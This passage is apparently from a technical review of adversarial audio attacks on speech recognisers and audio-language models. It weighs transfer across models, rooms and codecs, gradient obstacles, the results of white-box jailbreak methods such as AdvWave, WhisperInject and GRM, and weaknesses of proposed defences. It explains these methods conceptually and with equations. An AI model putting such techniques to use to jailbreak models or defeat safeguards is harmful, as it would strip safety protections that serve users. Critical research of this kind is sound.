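There is no reason to expect the argument about words to hold for pictures in general. CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors have to represent much more than writing. But this is a difference in training, and some audio encoders are trained more like CLIP. ImageBind, for example, learned to match sounds with pictures instead of transcripts. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked PandaGPT, which uses ImageBind, audible spoken instructions failed but optimised perturbations worked, so the successful attack did not depend on recognised words. Conversely, a system that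 extracts the writing from a picture and passes on only that text would limit attacks as strictly as a cascade that passes on only a transcript of speech.

If speech encoders such as Whisper blocked most of the influence that audio can have apart from its recognised words, the same attack should succeed much less often on audio than on images. Gupta and colleagues adapted to audio an attack that Qi and colleagues had used on images, and they report similar success rates for the two. Gupta and colleagues used a different model and a broader set of requests, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that passing through a speech encoder made the attack much less effective.

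## Whether attacks carry over to other models, rooms and codecs

An audio attack that always works as a digital file on one model can still fail on another model, or on the same model when someone plays the file through a loudspeaker. In older research, perturbations computed on one image classifier often fooled others, but perturbations that made one speech recogniser output a chosen sentence hardly ever worked on another.

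Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ on model A to obtain the output $y$, then tries it on model B. The transfer rate is

$$T = P\big(F_B(x+\delta) = y \,\big|\, F_A(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

The transfer rate from model A to model B covers only perturbations that already work on A, so an attack can succeed every time on A and still have a transfer rate of zero. If the attacker only wants B to make a mistake, any wrong output from B counts as a successful transfer.

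### Copies of the same recogniser

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech systems, tested whether attacks carry over between models under nearly ideal conditions for the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random seed. They then took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to alter them to be transcribed as one of 11 chosen sentences, such as "take a picture". This produced 17,243 altered recordings that worked on the copy under attack. None produced the chosen sentence on another copy, even among that copy's ten most likely transcripts.

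PGD did no better, as none of its 239,968 altered recordings transferred, although the attacked copy transcribed them all as the chosen sentence with more than 90% confidence. Training copies from the same seed didn't help either. Abdullah and colleagues blame small random differences in graphics processors' calculations, which are enough to make training produce a different network.

Some perturbations transferred when the target was close to the recogniser's original transcript. With the second most likely transcript as the target, the transfer rate was 6.5% for quiet perturbations and 40% for louder ones that the attacked copy transcribed as the target with high confidence. With the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. The copies were equally similar to one another in all these tests, so the choice of target and the strength of the perturbation affect transfer.

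*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also reports limited transfer of attacks between DeepSpeech and a newer transformer recogniser.

### Taking a recogniser apart

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recogniser at a time to find out what prevents transfer (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). On DeepSpeech the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five identical copies of each version, attacked each copy and tested the resulting audio on the other four.

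| Version of the small recogniser | Transfer rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 42% |
| Trained layers in place of fixed spectral features | 60% |
| Convolution in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording, not one per moment | 99% |
| 30 possible words, not 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits, not single digits | 4% |
| Pictures of digits, not recordings | 19% |

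The drop for four-digit sequences is about what simple multiplication predicts. If each digit transfers with probability 0.42, independently of the others, all four transfer with probability

$$0.42^4 \approx 0.03$$

For a sentence of 15 words, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Words in one recording aren't independent, but the calculation shows that long outputs can make transfer very rare without any special property of sound. The probabilities would multiply in the same way for an image attack that had to produce four chosen labels in the right order.

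The last row of the table weakly supports this view. The researchers flattened pictures of handwritten digits into a single row of numbers and put them through the audio recogniser's pipeline. Attacks transferred less often than they did with sound, although the same researchers saw about 100% transfer between ordinary image models. Flattening separates neighbouring pixels, so the test doesn't show that attacks on pictures generally transfer worse. But replacing sound with pictures, while keeping the rest of the recogniser the same, didn't raise transfer to the rates seen between image classifiers.

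Two of these obstacles apply less to current audio-language models. Their encoders and language models are usually transformers, not recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next. Their answers also don't need a label for every moment of the recording. But these models are far larger than the digit recogniser and choose from a far larger vocabulary, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters more at that size.

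### Perturbations that suit one model too well

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dispute the claim that gradient attacks on speech can't transfer. They suspected that the perturbations in the 2020 review relied on details of one DeepSpeech network, and that more robust features would carry over. They used the same basic attack on an early version of DeepSpeech, but simulated noise during the optimisation and kept the changes mostly within the frequencies of speech.

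They hid ten commands in two-second clips of songs, and five of the commands transferred:

| Hidden command | Next version of DeepSpeech | Microsoft's speech service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Where is my car" | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 |
| "How is the weather" | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 |
| "Open the front door" | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 |
| "Open the website" | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 |
| "Turn off the light" | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 |

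These results show that transfer is possible, but they make it look easier than it was. The recordings in each row are snapshots of the same attack at successive stages, so the table covers five commands, not hundreds of independent attempts. Chen and colleagues counted a recording as a success if the command appeared among the service's five most likely transcripts, or among DeepSpeech's ten most likely. The perturbations were also loud, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 12 dB. At 4 dB, the perturbation has two fifths of the music's power.

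Two commands never worked on the next version of DeepSpeech but often worked on Microsoft's service, which suggests that similarity between models doesn't decide whether an attack transfers. How closely the hidden command resembles speech may be a better predictor. Chen and colleagues noticed that attacks on longer clips could stretch or squeeze a word into an unnatural rhythm that the attacked network still recognized. Attacks on two-second clips produced rhythms closer to real speech and transferred better.

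This makes sense, because any good recogniser has to respond to the sounds of normal speech, whatever else it has learned. In the extreme case, the attacker just speaks the command. The spoken persuasive requests described in the previous section worked on several omni-models without any gradients, presumably because all of them recognised the words. People recognise the same words too, so attacks that transfer this way are hard to keep secret.

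Other attacks exploit a step that many recognisers share, the fixed calculation of spectral features. According to the 2020 review by Abdullah and colleagues, these attacks transfer widely and need fewer than 15 queries. Some produced noise that recognisers transcribed as a chosen command, and others left the speech clear to people but caused arbitrary transcription errors. None combined clear speech with a chosen transcript. Olivier and Raj later tried an attack of the second type on seven recognisers and found that it hardly raised the error rate at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB.

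### Pretraining and exact targets

Quieter perturbations can transfer too, if the recognisers have learned from speech in a similar way. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from recordings without transcripts, for instance by predicting parts that its developers have hidden. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, attacked two recognisers of this type, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, with a single perturbation:

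$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F_1(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(F_2(x+\delta),\,y\big) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The last term, weighted by $c$, keeps the perturbation small. They altered 85 recordings at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, used a third recogniser to decide when to stop, and tested the altered recordings on 12 other recognisers. They gave partial credit by scoring each transcript on the share of the target sentence it got right.

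| Recognisers tested | Number | Match with target sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained on the same type of audiobook speech | 6 | 50–81% |
| Pretrained on other or more varied speech | 2 | 20–22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

All eight pretrained recognisers also got the original sentence completely wrong by the study's measure. A further experiment suggests that pretraining itself is the cause. Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 networks without pretraining and found that attacks barely transferred between these networks and pretrained versions in either direction. The networks without pretraining were less accurate, but pretrained networks with similar or worse accuracy, fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, were still vulnerable.

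Olivier and colleagues suggest that an attack aiming for an exact transcription depends on many features, and carries over only if the second model shares all of them. Speech is redundant, so two recognisers can transcribe it well while relying on different frequencies. A network that has to predict missing parts of a recording must learn more of what is there, so two such networks should have more in common. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers didn't measure the overlap.

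The researchers used a classifier of small images to test whether exact targets make transfer harder. They tried to control the order of the top several labels, not just the most likely one. Transfer exceeded 30% for one label and fell to about 10% as they specified more, while success on the attacked classifier stayed above 95%. They also gave speech recognisers an easier target, adding the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript, and this worked on other recognisers 18% of the time. So both image and audio attacks transfer less when the target is as demanding as a sentence.

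Olivier and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during the attack, a technique called dropout. They found that without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the attacked model but did not transfer to other models at all. Tuning an attack to find the smallest perturbation on one model may therefore make it useless against others.

Recognisers that share an encoder are an intermediate case. Olivier and Raj computed perturbations on one recurrent recogniser and tested them on another with the same encoder but a different decoder. The second model's word error rate rose to 121% under perturbations meant to cause any error, but perturbations meant to produce a chosen sentence mostly failed. Many audio-language models use Whisper's encoder, so a perturbation that confuses one of them might confuse others without making them comply with the same harmful request.

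### Language models that see and hear

If image attacks used to transfer better than audio attacks mainly because audio attacks had to produce exact outputs, they should lose much of that advantage against language models that answer in sentences. This seems to have happened with jailbreaks. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) reports that image jailbreaks largely failed on models other than those they had been made to attack. The older gap therefore can't reflect a general difference between images and sound.

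Exact targets can't fully explain the difference. If they did, a jailbreak should transfer more easily than a chosen sentence, because any harmful answer counts as success. The models may also differ in how they refuse requests or in how their adapters translate an encoder's vectors for the language model, and an image classifier has neither a refusal mechanism nor an adapter of this kind.

*SoundBreak* cites work by Hao and colleagues (2025) in which altered images jailbroke closed commercial models at high rates. Image attacks may therefore still have an advantage over audio attacks, but far more researchers have worked on them, and a success rate doesn't measure how visible the changes were.

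The evidence on sound is less encouraging for an attacker. In experiments with VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, *SoundBreak* altered the soundtracks of videos to make models answer questions wrongly. It counted an attack as successful when a correct answer became incorrect. It also computed a single perturbation to use across many videos, and compared six objectives for computing it. The table shows the share of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers that became incorrect with two of these objectives and with all six combined.

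| What the attack optimises | General video questions | Questions about music | Descriptions of videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower probability of the correct answer | 10% | 11% | 50% |
| Change in the audio encoder's vectors | 89% | 13% | 57% |
| All six objectives combined | 96% | 14% | 59% |

The 96% that *SoundBreak* reports as its best result thus applies to one set of questions. The perturbation behind the first column seems to have carried over poorly to music, since the encoder attack reached 89% on the music questions when the researchers computed the perturbation on that set. So an attack can fail to carry over to new recordings even when the model stays the same. The last column is hard to interpret because all six objectives scored at least 41%, even those that did little elsewhere. An automatic judge compared free-text answers in that test, and some of the changes it found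 may have had little to do with the attack.

*SoundBreak* found only limited transfer to other models and encoders, even though its attack only had to cause an error, which is the easiest goal. The perturbations in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* did transfer to the recogniser VibeVoice-ASR. That paper attacked several encoders at once and fitted a perturbation to each recording, while *SoundBreak* used one perturbation across videos. Either difference could explain the better transfer. Testing picture and sound jailbreaks on the same set of omni-models, with the same number of models used to build each attack, would show whether any gap in transfer remains between them.

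### Loudspeakers, rooms and cameras

A file that an attacker uploads can reach the model almost unchanged. Sound that travels through a room cannot. The microphone records roughly

$$r = h * (x + \delta) + n$$

where $h$ describes the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, $*$ is convolution, which adds delayed and weakened copies of the sound, and $n$ is background noise.

A single reflection can disrupt an adversarial perturbation. Suppose a reflection half as strong as the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later. At 1,000 Hz the delay is 10 cycles, so the waves reinforce each other and the combined amplitude is 1.5 times that of the direct sound. At 1,050 Hz the delay is 10.5 cycles, so they partly cancel and the combined amplitude is only half that of the direct sound. Moving the microphone so that the reflection travels 17 centimetres further roughly swaps these results. Speech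 remains recognisable to people and machines because it contains many redundant cues, but a perturbation may depend on a precise balance of frequencies.

Background noise makes the attack harder. In the earlier worked example, a budget of 0.001 kept the perturbation at least 34 dB below the speech. If the speech reaches the microphone 20 dB above the background noise, the perturbation is at least 14 dB below the noise, with no more than a 25th of its power. The attack may still work, because an optimised perturbation affects the model more than random noise of the same power. Playing the audio louder raises the perturbation relative to the noise, but it also makes the speech louder, and someone in the room may notice.

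By 2020, only a few attacks that left the original sound clear had worked over the air. A review by Abdullah and colleagues lists their ranges as a few centimetres to two metres. According to the review, these attacks could take hours to compute, were sensitive to background noise, and needed access to the recogniser's weights and the victim's audio equipment. Only one attack of this kind worked over a telephone network, and it couldn't produce a transcript chosen by the attacker.

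*SoundBreak* cites a later attack on audio-language models, by Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), as evidence that adversarial sound can still work despite noise and echo in a room. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, however, lists the same attack as digitally delivered, and reports that it failed almost completely after compression with EnCodec, a neural-network codec. So even if an attack works in a room, it may not work after compression.

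Similar problems arise with images if an attacker prints a picture and relies on a camera to capture it. The photo may be taken from an angle, in different light or slightly out of focus. Blur mixes each point with its neighbours, much as echo mixes each moment with earlier ones, but usually over a shorter range. A reverberation of 0.3 seconds spreads each audio sample over 4,800 later ones at the sampling rate Whisper uses. A change of viewpoint has no close counterpart in sound, because it moves every part of the picture by a different amount. Neither set of obstacles is obviously worse, and an attacker can avoid both the camera and the room by uploading a file directly.

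### Surviving compression

Software may resize an uploaded picture or compress an uploaded recording. Audio codecs discard much of what people can't hear, so making a perturbation harder to hear can also make it less likely to survive compression. JPEG compression creates a similar tradeoff for pictures.

An attacker who knows what will happen to the file can include it in the optimisation. Let $C_b$ be compression at a randomly chosen bitrate $b$. The attack then minimises the average loss after compression:

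$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(C_b(x_\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_\delta$ is the altered recording. The same method works with random echoes instead of compression, or with random viewpoints and lighting for images.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* applied it to Opus, a codec that messaging apps and internet calls use. The researchers used EnCodec to turn each recording into vectors, changed the vectors and converted the result back to sound. They tested three audio-language models in the roles of a bank's voice agent, a screener of job interviews and a classifier of uploaded music. An attack counted as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's chosen text.

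At moderate bitrates, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. An attack that changed the waveform directly, with the same optimisation over bitrates and a matched signal-to-noise ratio, never succeeded more than 26% of the time. The perturbations computed for Opus also worked after MP3 compression, with success rates of 74% to 90% in the main comparison, and after AAC compression, with success rates of up to 84%. With AAC, the attack worked much better in music than in speech. Without compression at varied bitrates in the optimisation, success fell to zero for Opus at 32 kilobits per second or less.

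The paper goes too far in concluding that robustness to codecs depends on where the attacker makes the changes and not on the optimisation. Every successful recording is itself a waveform, so an attack that searches waveforms at the same signal-to-noise ratio could in principle have found it. The 26% limit shows only that the search failed, and a suitable perturbation may still have existed.

The waveform attack may have failed because it put more of its changes into high frequencies, where codecs preserve less detail. Opus has no usable gradient, so both attacks calculated gradients as if compression left the sound unchanged. Those gradients are least accurate at the frequencies the codec discards. The more successful attack kept 88% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where codecs preserve the most detail.

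An attacker can thus largely overcome compression by planning for it, at least when they have the model's weights. The same should hold for resizing and for a fixed telephone band, since their effects are predictable. Unknown rooms and camera angles are harder, because one perturbation must work for many of them and may need to be larger. Background noise and darkness set a physical limit, since better optimisation can't recover a signal too weak for the microphone or camera to pick up.

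However, attackers can't always overcome a processing step they know about. Żelasko and colleagues placed a vocoder, a network that regenerates the speech waveform, in front of a recogniser and attacked both together. The transcripts still differed greatly from the attacker's target phrases. A vocoder isn't a physical obstacle and its effect is predictable, so a better attack might overcome it.

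## Whether audio attack methods have simply been weaker

Audio may have seemed harder to attack than images because of the state of the research, rather than the signals or the models. Researchers had about ten years of practice attacking image models by the time anyone attacked audio-language models. The audio attacks were new, worked under stricter budgets and ran into software problems.

For a given model and budget, let $s^*$ be the share of requests on which at least one perturbation works, and let $g$ be the share on which one exists but the attack misses it. The measured success rate is then $s = s^* - g$. With $I$ for pictures and $A$ for sound, the measured gap is

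$$s_I - s_A = (s^*_I - s^*_A) + (g_A - g_I)$$

If weak methods explain the whole gap, audio models are no harder to attack than image models when the methods are equally strong. Better methods should then raise the success rate on the same audio models, with the same requests, the same judge and no larger budget. A higher success rate doesn't support this explanation if it comes from a louder perturbation or from a model that refuses less.

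Weaker attack methods can only explain results in which audio attacks succeeded less often than image attacks. Hughes and colleagues found the opposite in tests that used no gradients, where spoken requests succeeded more often than requests shown as images.

### Blocked gradients and scarce models

A spectrogram is differentiable in principle, but developers often compute it with a numerical library that doesn't record how the result depends on the audio samples, so the gradient stops there. Rewriting the code to let the gradient through, as Krishnan and colleagues did, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the obstacle delays the attacker but doesn't protect the model.

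Image software can also block gradients, for instance when it resizes a photograph, but an attacker can avoid that step by starting from a picture of the right size. An attacker who needs a playable recording cannot skip the conversion to a spectrogram, because the spectrogram has to come from a sound.

Researchers also had few models to test attacks on. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) mostly attacked models they had built themselves, because well-known chatbots such as Claude 2.1 didn't accept audio. They joined a speech encoder to two open language models, Flan-T5-XL and Mistral 7B. Neither had explicit safety training, so they trained the combined models to refuse harmful requests.

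The field was so new that three papers in about a year claimed to be the first of their kind. Peri and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of jailbreaks on such models. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2025) claimed the first white-box jailbreak method for audio-language models, although Peri and colleagues had already used gradients to jailbreak them. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) then claimed the first white-box attack on the speech input of a safety-trained model. Kang and colleagues considered no existing audio jailbreak comparable to theirs, so they measured it against text attacks read aloud. A method can easily beat that baseline and still miss many of the adversarial perturbations that exist.

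### Discrete codes

SpeechGPT, an open model that turns speech into discrete codes, is harder to attack with gradients, and rewriting its code wouldn't help. Kang and colleagues write the step that chooses a code as

$$I(x) = \arg\min_{i}\ \|x - c_i\|_2^2$$

where $x$ is the encoder's vector for a short stretch of sound and $c_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. Suppose $x$ is a single number and the centres are at 0 and 1. The code switches at $x = 0.5$ and its slope is zero everywhere else, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction in which to change the sound. This is the gradient shattering mentioned earlier.

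Kang and colleagues' AdvWave splits the search into two phases. The first finds codes that make the language model likely to comply when they follow the request, without considering the sound. The second looks for a sound that the encoder will turn into those codes. Because the code itself has no usable slope, the attacker can instead follow the slope of the distance to the wanted cluster centre until the code switches. In the example, the squared distance from 0.3 to the centre at 1 is 0.49, and it falls by about 0.014 when $x$ rises to 0.31.

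On SpeechGPT, AdvWave succeeded on 60.3% of 520 requests, according to a language model fine-tuned as a judge. Simply reading the requests aloud succeeded on 5.3%, and the best of the text attacks read aloud succeeded on 17.0%.

Ma, Luo and colleagues averaged an 89% success rate on SpeechGPT without using gradients. They call their setting white-box, but their attacker sees only the codes, the software that turns codes back into sound, and a loss value for each attempt. The attack tries replacement codes at each position, keeps the ones that lower the loss, and then adjusts a recording until it produces the chosen codes. This resembles GCG, except that GCG uses the gradient to shortlist candidate codes.

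The rise from 60.3% to 89% probably overstates the progress. Ma, Luo and colleagues used 60 questions and judged the answers mostly by hand. Plain reading succeeded on 23% of their questions, and an earlier method that wraps the request in a fictional scenario reached 75% without access to the model's internals. Their success rate also rose as they allowed more noise, passing 93% at a noise budget of 0.1.

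Gradient shattering can't explain much outside models like SpeechGPT. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary PGD succeeded on 79.5% of recordings against Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% against LLaMA-Omni. Kang and colleagues, who also tested both models, describe shattering as a general problem for audio-language models, but they note that a model without the coding step doesn't need the two phases. Krishnan and colleagues left out models with shattered gradients, and their attack on sound was still weaker than their attack on text.

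### Six attacks in order

The table lists the white-box attacks roughly in order of publication. WhisperInject is Kim and colleagues' method, and its figures come from the February 2026 version of their paper. GRM is Wang, Na and colleagues' attack on selected pitch bands.

| Study | Models | Limit on the change | Requests | Judge | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peri and colleagues | Their own | Described as barely perceptible | 180, in 360 recordings | Claude 2.1 | 90% |
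| Kang and colleagues (AdvWave) | SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni | Sound added after the request, no $\epsilon$ | 520 | Fine-tuned language model | 74.6% |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni | 0.05 | 246, in three voices | Agreement with the request | 79.5%, 91.7% |
| Ma, Luo and colleagues | SpeechGPT | Added codes, plus noise | 60 | Mostly people | 89% |
| Kim and colleagues (WhisperInject) | Five, from the Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Gemma 3n families | 0.2 | 23 (AdvBench), 100 (JailbreakBench) | StrongREJECT | 70.5%, 46.4% |
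| Wang, Na and colleagues (GRM) | Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni2, MERaLiON-2 | 0.5 per spectrogram cell | 104 | Llama Guard 3 | 88.5% |

The success rates in the table don't rise steadily over time. Peri and colleagues got the earliest, 90%, with the standard PGD step from work on images, and only one later rate is higher. If researchers had needed years to learn how to attack sound, the first attempt should have gone worse. But Peri and colleagues did their models' safety training themselves, and a commercial developer's training might have been harder to overcome.

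The WhisperInject paper also reports average success rates of 86.7% on AdvBench and 67.0% on JailbreakBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, but only for the method's first stage. That stage changes the spectrogram until the model produces a harmful answer of its own that a judge scores at least 9 out of 10. The second stage then alters a harmless recording, such as a question about the weather, to make the model give that answer. The complete attack succeeded on 70.5% of AdvBench requests and 46.4% of JailbreakBench requests.

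### Separating method, budget and target

The rates in the table are hard to compare, because the studies differ in almost everything except the general approach. Three of them attacked Qwen2-Audio with requests from AdvBench in synthetic speech, which allows a closer look:

| Study | Unaltered speech | Attack | What counts as a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | 1.5% | 88.4% | The judge finds the answer harmful and relevant |
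| Djanibekov and colleagues | 0% | 79.5% | The answer agrees to the request |
| Wang, Na and colleagues | 19.2% | 92.3% | Llama Guard 3 flags the answer |

The results for unaltered speech, with no attack, differ by 19 points, which is more than the 13 points separating the three attacks. The ranking of the attacks could therefore come from differences in the judges, the voices or the choice of requests.

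LLaMA-Omni is an even clearer case. Djanibekov and colleagues report that it complied with none of the unaltered requests. Kang and colleagues found that it complied with 52.3% according to their judge, and with 92.8% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase. Much of the difference probably comes from answers that neither refuse nor agree. AdvWave raised the judge's figure by 23 points, to 75.1%, compared with a gain of 87 points on Qwen2-Audio.

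Counting agreement as success can inflate an attack's results. One answer that Djanibekov and colleagues list as a jailbreak opens by agreeing to write a book that promotes illegal drugs, then summarises *The Great Gatsby*. They also found that the perturbations tended to garble sensitive words. Whisper transcribed one altered request about building a bomb at home as one about building a van. If Qwen2-Audio made the same error, its agreement wouldn't show that the attack had overcome a refusal. In a similar example from Wang, Na and colleagues, the model offers a guide to writing a film script instead of the harmful program, but Llama Guard 3 classified that answer as safe.

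Changing the requests matters as much. WhisperInject scored 24 points lower on JailbreakBench than on AdvBench with the same models, budget and judge. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to JailbreakBench's more explicit requests, which trigger stronger refusals.

High success can also mean that a model is easy to jailbreak by any method. Wang, Na and colleagues tested the speech-specific jailbreak described earlier, which spells a harmful word aloud and uses no optimisation. Its average success rate on the same four models was 90.4%, slightly higher than GRM's.

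The best evidence on the effect of the attack method comes from tests that change only the method. Wang, Na and colleagues ran several versions of their attack on Qwen2-Audio, all with the same limit on how much each spectrogram cell could change.

| Perturbation | Successes on 104 requests |
| --- | --- |
| Random noise, no optimisation | 22 |
| Optimised, all 128 pitch bands | 82 |
| Optimised, 48 bands chosen at random | 86 |
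| Optimised, 48 bands chosen by GRM's ranking | 96 |

Any perturbation confined to 48 bands is also a permitted perturbation of all 128, so the best perturbation of all the bands must do at least as well as the one GRM found. But the search over all the bands succeeded on 14 fewer of the 104 test requests, which puts it at least 13 percentage points below the success rate possible under the same limit. The search may have failed to lower the loss enough, or it may have fit the training requests too closely, since the attack computes one perturbation on 416 requests and tests it on 104 others. In either case, a better method raised success on the same model without a larger limit.

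The choice of target answer can also affect an attack's success. Kang and colleagues compared a fixed target, "Sure!", with one adapted to each request, which they based on how the model began its answer to a harmless version of that request. The adapted target raised success on all three models they tested. WhisperInject's first stage serves a similar purpose, since an answer the model has already produced should be easier to obtain again than one somebody else wrote. Kim and colleagues don't compare WhisperInject with earlier audio attacks, which they consider too different in their aims and models.

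Even ordinary PGD needs careful tuning. Djanibekov and colleagues found that large step sizes made more attacks fail. The attack took 600 to 800 steps to succeed on 80% of samples against Qwen2-Audio, and 400 to 700 against LLaMA-Omni. A researcher who stopped after 200 steps could have concluded that both models were robust.

### Stricter and looser budgets

Limits on how much an audio jailbreak can change each sample range from 0.001 to 0.5, so not all audio attacks have faced strict limits. Djanibekov and colleagues allowed 50 times as much change per sample as Krishnan and colleagues. Speech in the earlier worked example had a typical level of 0.05, so a perturbation that changed every sample by 0.05 would be as loud as that speech.

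The perturbations found by Djanibekov and colleagues made Whisper get about 11% of words wrong on average across eight categories of request, close to the 12% caused by random noise at a limit of about 0.2. But random noise at a limit of about 0.1, twice the attack's limit, jailbroke neither model. The loose limit alone doesn't explain the attack's success, because the attacker also had to find the right perturbation.

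Random noise hardly helped against Qwen2-Audio in the GRM tests either, succeeding on 22 of 104 requests, compared with 20 for unaltered speech. GRM's own perturbation left speech easy to understand, with an STOI of 0.978. Its limit of 0.5 applies to spectrogram cells, so it isn't comparable with a limit of 0.5 on a waveform.

These results are weak evidence of what a better method could achieve at a budget of 0.001. Djanibekov and colleagues had higher success, but they fitted a louder perturbation to each recording, while Krishnan and colleagues needed one nearly inaudible perturbation that worked on hundreds of new requests. The higher success could come from the larger budget, the easier task, or both.

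Quiet perturbations can work when the attacker fits them to individual recordings. In tests by Alexos and colleagues, a model with ordinary safety tuning gave unsafe answers to about half the requests under attack, with signal-to-noise ratios above 50 dB. This suggests that making one perturbation work on many requests may be a bigger obstacle than the strict perturbation budget, although the models and judges differ between studies.

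WhisperInject has the opposite problem, because it doesn't make good use of a larger budget. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model, it succeeded on 20 of 23 requests at a budget of 0.2, 15 at 0.3 and 19 at 0.5, as scored by StrongREJECT. Any perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3, so the search at 0.3 missed perturbations that exist, unless the drop comes from randomness in the judging. Results from the newest audio attacks may therefore still understate how vulnerable the models are.

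### What happened with image defences

Some image classifiers have seemed robust because the attacks used to test them were weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, all of which had been claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or misleading. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

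The attacks avoided relying on the defended model's gradient rather than searching harder along it. If a defence rounded the pixel values, for instance, the attacker could run the real rounding step to get the model's answer but calculate the gradient as if that step were smooth. The attack on Opus compression in the previous section used the same method on audio. AdvWave's second phase uses a related idea, replacing a code that jumps between values with a distance that changes smoothly.

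SpeechGPT's discrete codes hinder standard attacks as a defence would, although its developers didn't choose them for that purpose. A low success rate for PGD on such a model mainly shows that PGD is the wrong attack. The precedent applies less well to models with continuous input, because their gradients are intact and a low success rate must have another cause.

The precedent also casts doubt on recent audio defences. Djanibekov and colleagues report that 97.6% of their attack recordings, including unsuccessful ones, produced no jailbreak after faint random noise was added, and 99.2% produced none after denoising. Their own defence, which copies parts of the model's internal activity from a clean version of the recording, stopped up to 99.9%. In the safety tests, the clean version was the original recording, which a real defender wouldn't have.

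They argue that a defence that resists an attacker with full access to the model doesn't need to be tested against weaker attackers. But they computed the perturbations on the undefended model, so the attacker could not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could include it in the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did with image defences.

Peri and colleagues also proposed adding random noise that the encoder could tolerate, reasoning that it would drown out the perturbation. GRM's perturbation was much harder to drown out. When Wang, Na and colleagues added Gaussian noise, GRM's successes on Qwen2-Audio fell only from 96 to 95 of 104, though local smoothing cut them to 59. The studies may have used different noise levels, but one attack's failure under noise doesn't mean that others will fail.

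### If sound still falls behind

Audio attacks have improved, but the immaturity of the methods may explain only part of the difference, because image attacks can improve too. If well-optimised audio attacks still succeeded less often than equally well-optimised image attacks with equally noticeable perturbations, something about the signals, encoders or safety training would have to explain the rest.

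None of the six studies in this section also attacked pictures, so none of them tests whether audio attack methods have simply been weaker. The closest test is Dou and colleagues' comparison on ImageBind. At small budgets, the older attack did better on pictures than on sound, while CrossFire did better on sound. Weak methods therefore accounted for all of the older attack's advantage on pictures. But the picture and sound budgets weren't matched by how noticeable the changes are to people, and ImageBind has no refusals to overcome.

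A persistent gap would also be difficult to interpret, because researchers can't measure $s^*$ directly, and failing to find a successful perturbation is only weak evidence that none exists. The case that immature methods don't explain the gap would be stronger if several different audio methods levelled off at the same success rate, even with much more computation, while image methods levelled off at a higher one.

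Researchers could test much of this on models that have already been attacked. Krishnan and colleagues used a budget of 0.001 on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3N. GRM has since worked on Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, and WhisperInject on versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3N. Running these newer methods on the waveform at 0.001, with the same 480 test requests and the same judge, would show how much of the original attack's weakness came from its method. It would also provide a stronger audio attack to compare with the image attack suggested earlier for the same experiment.
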